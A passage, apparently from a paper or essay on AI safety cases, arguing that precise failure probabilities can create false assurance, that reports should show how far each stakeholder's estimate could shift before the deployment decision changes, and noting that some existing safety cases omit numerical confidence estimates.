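Nobody can tell whether the probability of an unprecedented failure is 0.20 or 0.17, and a table of decimals may give readers more confidence than the evidence justifies. Buhl and colleagues report a similar criticism of safety cases in general, that they create a false sense of assurance. There is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective.

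Each stakeholder's verdict depends less on precise figures than a pooled estimate does. Stakeholder 1 should still want the system if their estimate of 0.01 is nine times too low, and stakeholder 2 should still refuse it if their estimate of 0.20 is twice too high, so their disagreement is real even if both estimates are rough. But if stakeholder 2 had said 0.17 instead of 0.20, the linear pool would have fallen from 0.105 to 0.09, and the group would have used the system. A safety case should report how far each estimate could move before the decision changed, and it should round all other figures.

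A safety case can also leave out numerical estimates. RobotCorp's gives no figures for confidence or remaining doubt because the case is still too immature to support them. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's case didn't assess confidence either, since they thought doing so was most useful once the argument was logically sound and the developer had dealt with the objections to it.
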